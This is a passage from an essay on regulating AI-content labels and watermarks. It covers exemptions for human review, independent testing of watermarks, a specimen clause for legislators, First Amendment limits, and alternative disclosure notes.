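Exemptions for human review fail mainly because a publisher can claim a review at almost no cost. Requiring proof that the review took place makes the claim more expensive but adds little to an honest publisher's costs. At €30 an hour, spending one more minute to save the editor's notes adds €0.50 to the €8.81 cost of fully checking an article in the earlier example.

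Cowx and Kerr's finding on the burden of proof gives some support for this, although countries that put the burden on taxpayers may also differ in other ways. The Commission goes part of the way by expecting companies that have not signed the Code to show how they comply. But guidance can't shift the legal burden of proof, and a court may require the authority to prove its case before imposing a fine. Legislators would have to write the duty to keep records into the law, so that a missing record is itself a breach.

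A publisher can forge a record, but it then has a false document on file and an editor who knows about it, which is a worse position than having exploited a vague exemption. A more common response might be to label everything, as California's businesses did with cancer warnings.

The weak point in rules on marks is that providers choose their own tests. Independent testing would help only if someone also decides what a mark has to survive. Fábrega and colleagues point out that one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, and another the reverse, so neither is simply "more robust". Six of the documents they studied call for marks as robust "as technically feasible", but a developer can't tell from that wording which of the two to build. Maximum robustness isn't a sensible goal either, because the most robust visible watermark would cover the whole picture.

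Independent tests cost money and need repeating with every new model. Companies can also recognize the tester. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected a laboratory test, as US regulators announced in 2015. An AI provider could similarly put stronger watermarks on text generated for accounts registered by a regulator. Inspectors should therefore use ordinary accounts and collect some of their samples from published texts.

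No list or test works well for long, and legislators can be slow to fix a known flaw, as the tobacco tax gap shows. The Commission promises to review its Guidelines "as soon as necessary" in view of enforcement, court rulings and new technology, but it sets no date for the review, after which it may amend or withdraw them. A list of exempt edits that expires after two years would force a decision. Announcing a rule's later stages in advance, as Chile did, is gentler because companies can plan for them.

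When rules are revised often, small publishers have to keep relearning them, and companies with lobbyists get more chances to influence them. Publishers may also rush content out before a stricter version takes effect, as American investors rushed to sell assets before the tax increase of 1987.

### A broad mark and a narrow label

Legislators want to know about as much AI content as possible, but readers stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. A rule can partly satisfy both by requiring marks on a broad range of content and labels on a narrow one. Most people never see a mark, so the owner of an article loses few readers by adding one. L in the crossing model is then close to zero, and hardly anyone has a reason to redesign content to avoid the mark.

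Article 50 and China's rules already have roughly this structure, though exceptions make the EU's marking duty narrower than it could be. A broad mark is useful even when it is too weak to settle individual cases. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* compares this use of watermarks to testing wastewater for a disease, which lets officials learn how far an infection has spread without testing individual people.

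Suppose a regulator runs 10,000 short news articles through a watermark detector that catches 39% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is how SynthID-Text performed on 200-token passages in the tests by Nemecek and colleagues. The detector flags 500. If W is the number of watermarked articles, then

0.39W + 0.01(10,000 − W) = 500,

so W is about 1,050. The regulator can't tell which of the 500 flags are among the 90 or so false alarms, and should not fine anyone on that evidence. But it has a reasonable estimate that a tenth of the articles carry the watermark. If labels on the same sites fell by half over a year and that share stayed the same, it would know to look for relabeling. Articles from systems without a watermark would be missing from the count.

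One drawback of marks is that they can reveal who made the content. A mark needs to show only that AI made the content, and the Commission says providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Some American laws require more information. According to Fábrega and colleagues, Colorado's requires the tool, date and time, and Utah's requires the initial author and anyone who later changed the content. People who worry about being identified then have a good reason to use a tool that adds no marks.

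An attacker who has studied enough marked images can also forge the mark, adding it to a genuine photograph as false evidence that AI made it. This could help a politician discredit an embarrassing photograph.

The arrangement also depends on keeping the mark separate from the label. If platforms turn every mark into a visible label, as Meta did when it put "Made with AI" on lightly retouched photographs, photographers will have as much reason to avoid the mark as the label, and will look for software that doesn't add one.

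### A specimen clause

The following draft combines most of these devices. It is an illustration that no legislature has considered, and it leaves out the marking duty and its tests.

> 1. Anyone who publishes an image, recording or video in the course of professional activity must label it if (a) an AI system generated or altered any part of it, and (b) its making or editing would probably give people in the foreseeable audience a false belief about what happened, who said or did something, or what a product is like.
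> 2. Anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text on a matter of public interest in the course of professional activity must label it, unless a named person checked its facts before publication. Words count as text whether people read or hear them, and whether they reach everyone at once or one person at a time.
> 3. Edits listed in the Annex need no label, unless the publisher knew or should have noticed that together they changed the meaning.
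> 4. An edited item must be compared with the earliest version that the publisher had or could have obtained by asking. All edits count together, whoever made them and whatever tool they used.
> 5. A publisher that relies on a check under paragraph 2 or on the Annex must keep records that show why it may do so.
> 6. Authorities must disregard any step that a publisher took mainly to avoid a label, unless the step changed how much of the content AI made, how well a person checked it, or what the audience would believe.
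> 7. The Annex lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it.

The Annex's list would include dust removal, color correction, spelling correction and captions that transcribe speech. It could also include minor cropping and blurring, because paragraphs 3 and 4 deal with their combined effect.

The table applies the draft and three simpler triggers to six cases. "Substantial AI alteration" means AI made or changed a large part of the item, with each edit judged separately. "Misleading effect" means the test in paragraph 1(b) alone, applied to every kind of AI content.

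| Case | Any AI use | Substantial AI alteration | Misleading effect | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news photograph after AI dust removal and color correction | Label | No label | No label | No label |
| An AI summary of a council decision that an editor only skimmed | Label | Label | No label, unless it contains an error | Label |
| A real car in front of an AI-made mountain road | Label | Label | No label | No label |
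| A lifelike synthetic voice, modeled on nobody in particular, reading a reporter's article | Label | Label | Unclear | Unclear |
| The charity photograph of the mayor after four small edits | Label | No label | Label | Label |
| A genuine video of a council meeting with AI captions | Label | No label | No label, unless the captions are wrong | No label, unless the publisher should have noticed an error |

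Readers would benefit most from labels on the mayor's photograph, which now suggests a bribe, and the summary, whose facts nobody has checked. A rule covering "any AI use" would label both, but it would also label the dust removal, the car and the captions, which are trivial. A rule covering "substantial AI alteration" would label the car but not the mayor's photograph.

A "misleading effect" test works for the mayor example but not for the summary. An accurate summary misleads nobody, so it needs no label under this test, but if it contains an error, an editor who only skimmed it won't know that it needs one. People can judge what a picture suggests by looking at it, but they can't spot a wrong figure in a budget report without checking the budget. The draft therefore makes labels on text depend on whether someone checked it.

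The captions have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the software drops one word, "I did not take the money" becomes "I did take the money". A small note that AI wrote the captions would be useful there, though trivial on thousands of other videos.

It is unclear under the draft whether listeners who mistake the synthetic voice for a person reading have a false belief about "who said or did something". The Commission treats a cloned podcast presenter as a deepfake, but not an AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, provided nobody is deceived about the narrator's identity. An invented newsreader falls between these examples. Legislators could settle the point by adding "or whether a real person is speaking" to paragraph 1(b), but that would also require labels on many harmless recordings.

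A determined publisher could still work around the draft. It could pay an outside firm to approve a thousand summaries a day without really checking them and to keep perfect records, and an inspector could expose this only by finding errors. Or it could make all four edits to the mayor's photograph by hand, so that paragraph 1 wouldn't apply.

### Objections to such a rule

The uncertainty would be hardest on small publishers such as local papers, which don't have a national newspaper's lawyers to ask whether a picture would mislead people. The list of exempt edits would settle most of their questions, and a regulator could answer the others in advance, free of charge. The regulator could also start with a warning when a publisher makes an honest mistake. The Commission already wants authorities to consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional, and to take account of a small company's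 economic viability. Publishers who want to avoid labeling could also use the published answers to work out what they can leave unlabeled, so the answers should expire when the list does.

Under the draft, a satirical picture of the mayor stuffing banknotes into a letterbox needs no label if the audience would see the joke. A deadpan fake interview does need one, even though it may only be funny because people believe it for ten seconds. The EU's lighter rules for satire allow the label to be discreet but don't allow it to be delayed. A legislature could let satirists disclose the use of AI at the end, but some viewers would leave before then and still believe the interview was real. Satirists who can't predict whether a court will decide that the audience would see the joke may drop the idea, and no wording removes that risk completely.

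In the United States, a labeling law also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have been more tolerant of rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. Political speech gets much stronger protection. Louisiana's governor vetoed a 2024 labeling bill, citing First Amendment concerns and the need for more study of generative AI. By contrast, Fábrega and colleagues report that the Federal Communications Commission tentatively concluded that its own proposed disclosure rule for political advertisements would promote the amendment's goals by helping voters judge what they see.

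The size of the label probably matters as much as the principle. A Pennsylvania bill's requirements included a mark covering 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity. A campaign could fairly argue that such a mark hides its message. A short line of text under the picture would be easier to defend. The draft's limit to misleading pictures would also help, because a state has a stronger reason to correct a false impression than to report which software somebody used.

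Label fatigue is mostly an argument for a narrow trigger. If a newspaper uses AI in 80 of the 100 items it publishes in a day and three of those would mislead people, a rule triggered by any AI use requires 80 labels, which don't help readers pick out the three. But under a narrow rule, readers who see only three labels may trust the other 97 items more than they should.

Some critics would drop AI from the rule and target deception regardless of the tool used. Fábrega and colleagues observe that people committed fraud, spread disinformation and plagiarized long before AI, and that legislators rarely explain how a label would help with any of these. Germani and Spitale add that disinformation depends on an intention to deceive, which can't be inferred from how someone made a text.

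For pictures, this is the strongest of the objections. Deleting paragraph 1(a) from the draft would extend the rule to the handmade version of the mayor's photograph and the staged one with a lookalike. But the regulator would lose marks as a starting point and gain a general power over misleading pictures, which governments could use against newspapers they dislike. Requiring AI involvement keeps that power smaller. Legislators could leave handmade fakes to the laws on fraud, defamation and misleading advertising, and accept that some would carry no label.

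For text, a rule that covered only deception would no longer require publishers to check AI summaries or admit that they haven't. Some readers also want to know when AI was used even if the text is accurate, and publishers would not have to tell them.

### Other proposals for reform

Fábrega and colleagues recommend that legislators adapt labeling rules to the context, partly because a blanket rule is more likely to conflict with free speech and to catch ordinary activity. Adapting rules this way makes each one easier to justify, but it also creates another category boundary. Seventeen of the documents they studied deal with election and political communication. If only "election advertisements" need a label, a campaign group can describe its video as educational and leave out the candidate's name. A context-specific rule therefore needs as much attention to close substitutes as any other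 rule.

They also have serious concerns about making it a crime to remove a label or mark. Seven of the documents forbid removal, and only an Ohio bill limited the ban to people who meant to conceal that AI made the content. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can destroy a watermark by accident, and researchers have to remove watermarks to test how strong they are. A broad duty to mark content needs some protection against deliberate removal, but a ban with Ohio's limit and an exception for research would do less damage than a general one.

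Fábrega and colleagues also want legislators to decide who controls watermark detection, and to work with experts to choose between competing technical properties instead of leaving the choice to engineers. Many watermarks can be read only with a secret key, so the public has to trust whoever holds it. If the key holder's detector wrongly reported "no watermark" for an embarrassing text, outsiders might have no way of noticing. Of the 14 documents that require some form of imperceptible disclosure, only two mention detection. A law that omits it could in principle accept a watermark that nobody can detect.

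The proposal that differs most from the others is to replace the yes-or-no label with a short account of how the work was made. Germani and Spitale describe a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarize background documents and suggest headlines, after which editors choose, rewrite and check everything. They ask which of these steps an "AI-generated" label would refer to. In another example, a research group uses a language model to restructure a paper's introduction and tighten its prose. Readers would learn more from a sentence explaining this, and stating that the researchers checked the claims themselves, than from a label.

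They answer two objections in advance. They concede that labels may deter some careless deception, but argue that labels also stigmatize honest work and make people less critical of whatever has no label. They also accept that people want to know when someone has used AI, but think people really want to know what it did and whether anyone checked the result.

Our newspaper's council summary could carry this note: "AI drafted this summary from our reporter's article. Ana Ruiz checked the figures against the council's minutes." Readers would learn more from this than from an icon. The newspaper would also have less reason to relabel the summary, because it has no all-or-nothing label to avoid and gets credit for checking the figures.

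The weakness is that publishers write the notes themselves. A newspaper could describe its process as "We use AI responsibly to support our journalists" and paste that under every article. A law could require each note to state what AI did, who checked the result and what they checked it against. An inspector could then check Ana Ruiz's note by asking her for the minutes.

Notes of this kind suit a newspaper with forty articles a day better than a platform with millions of posts. Germani and Spitale accept that the notes can't scale to billions of items, and would use watermarks for automated content such as bot networks and spam. A content farm fits neither case, because it publishes thousands of articles but does so under a masthead. It would have to either admit in each article's note that nobody had checked it or make up a reviewer's name.
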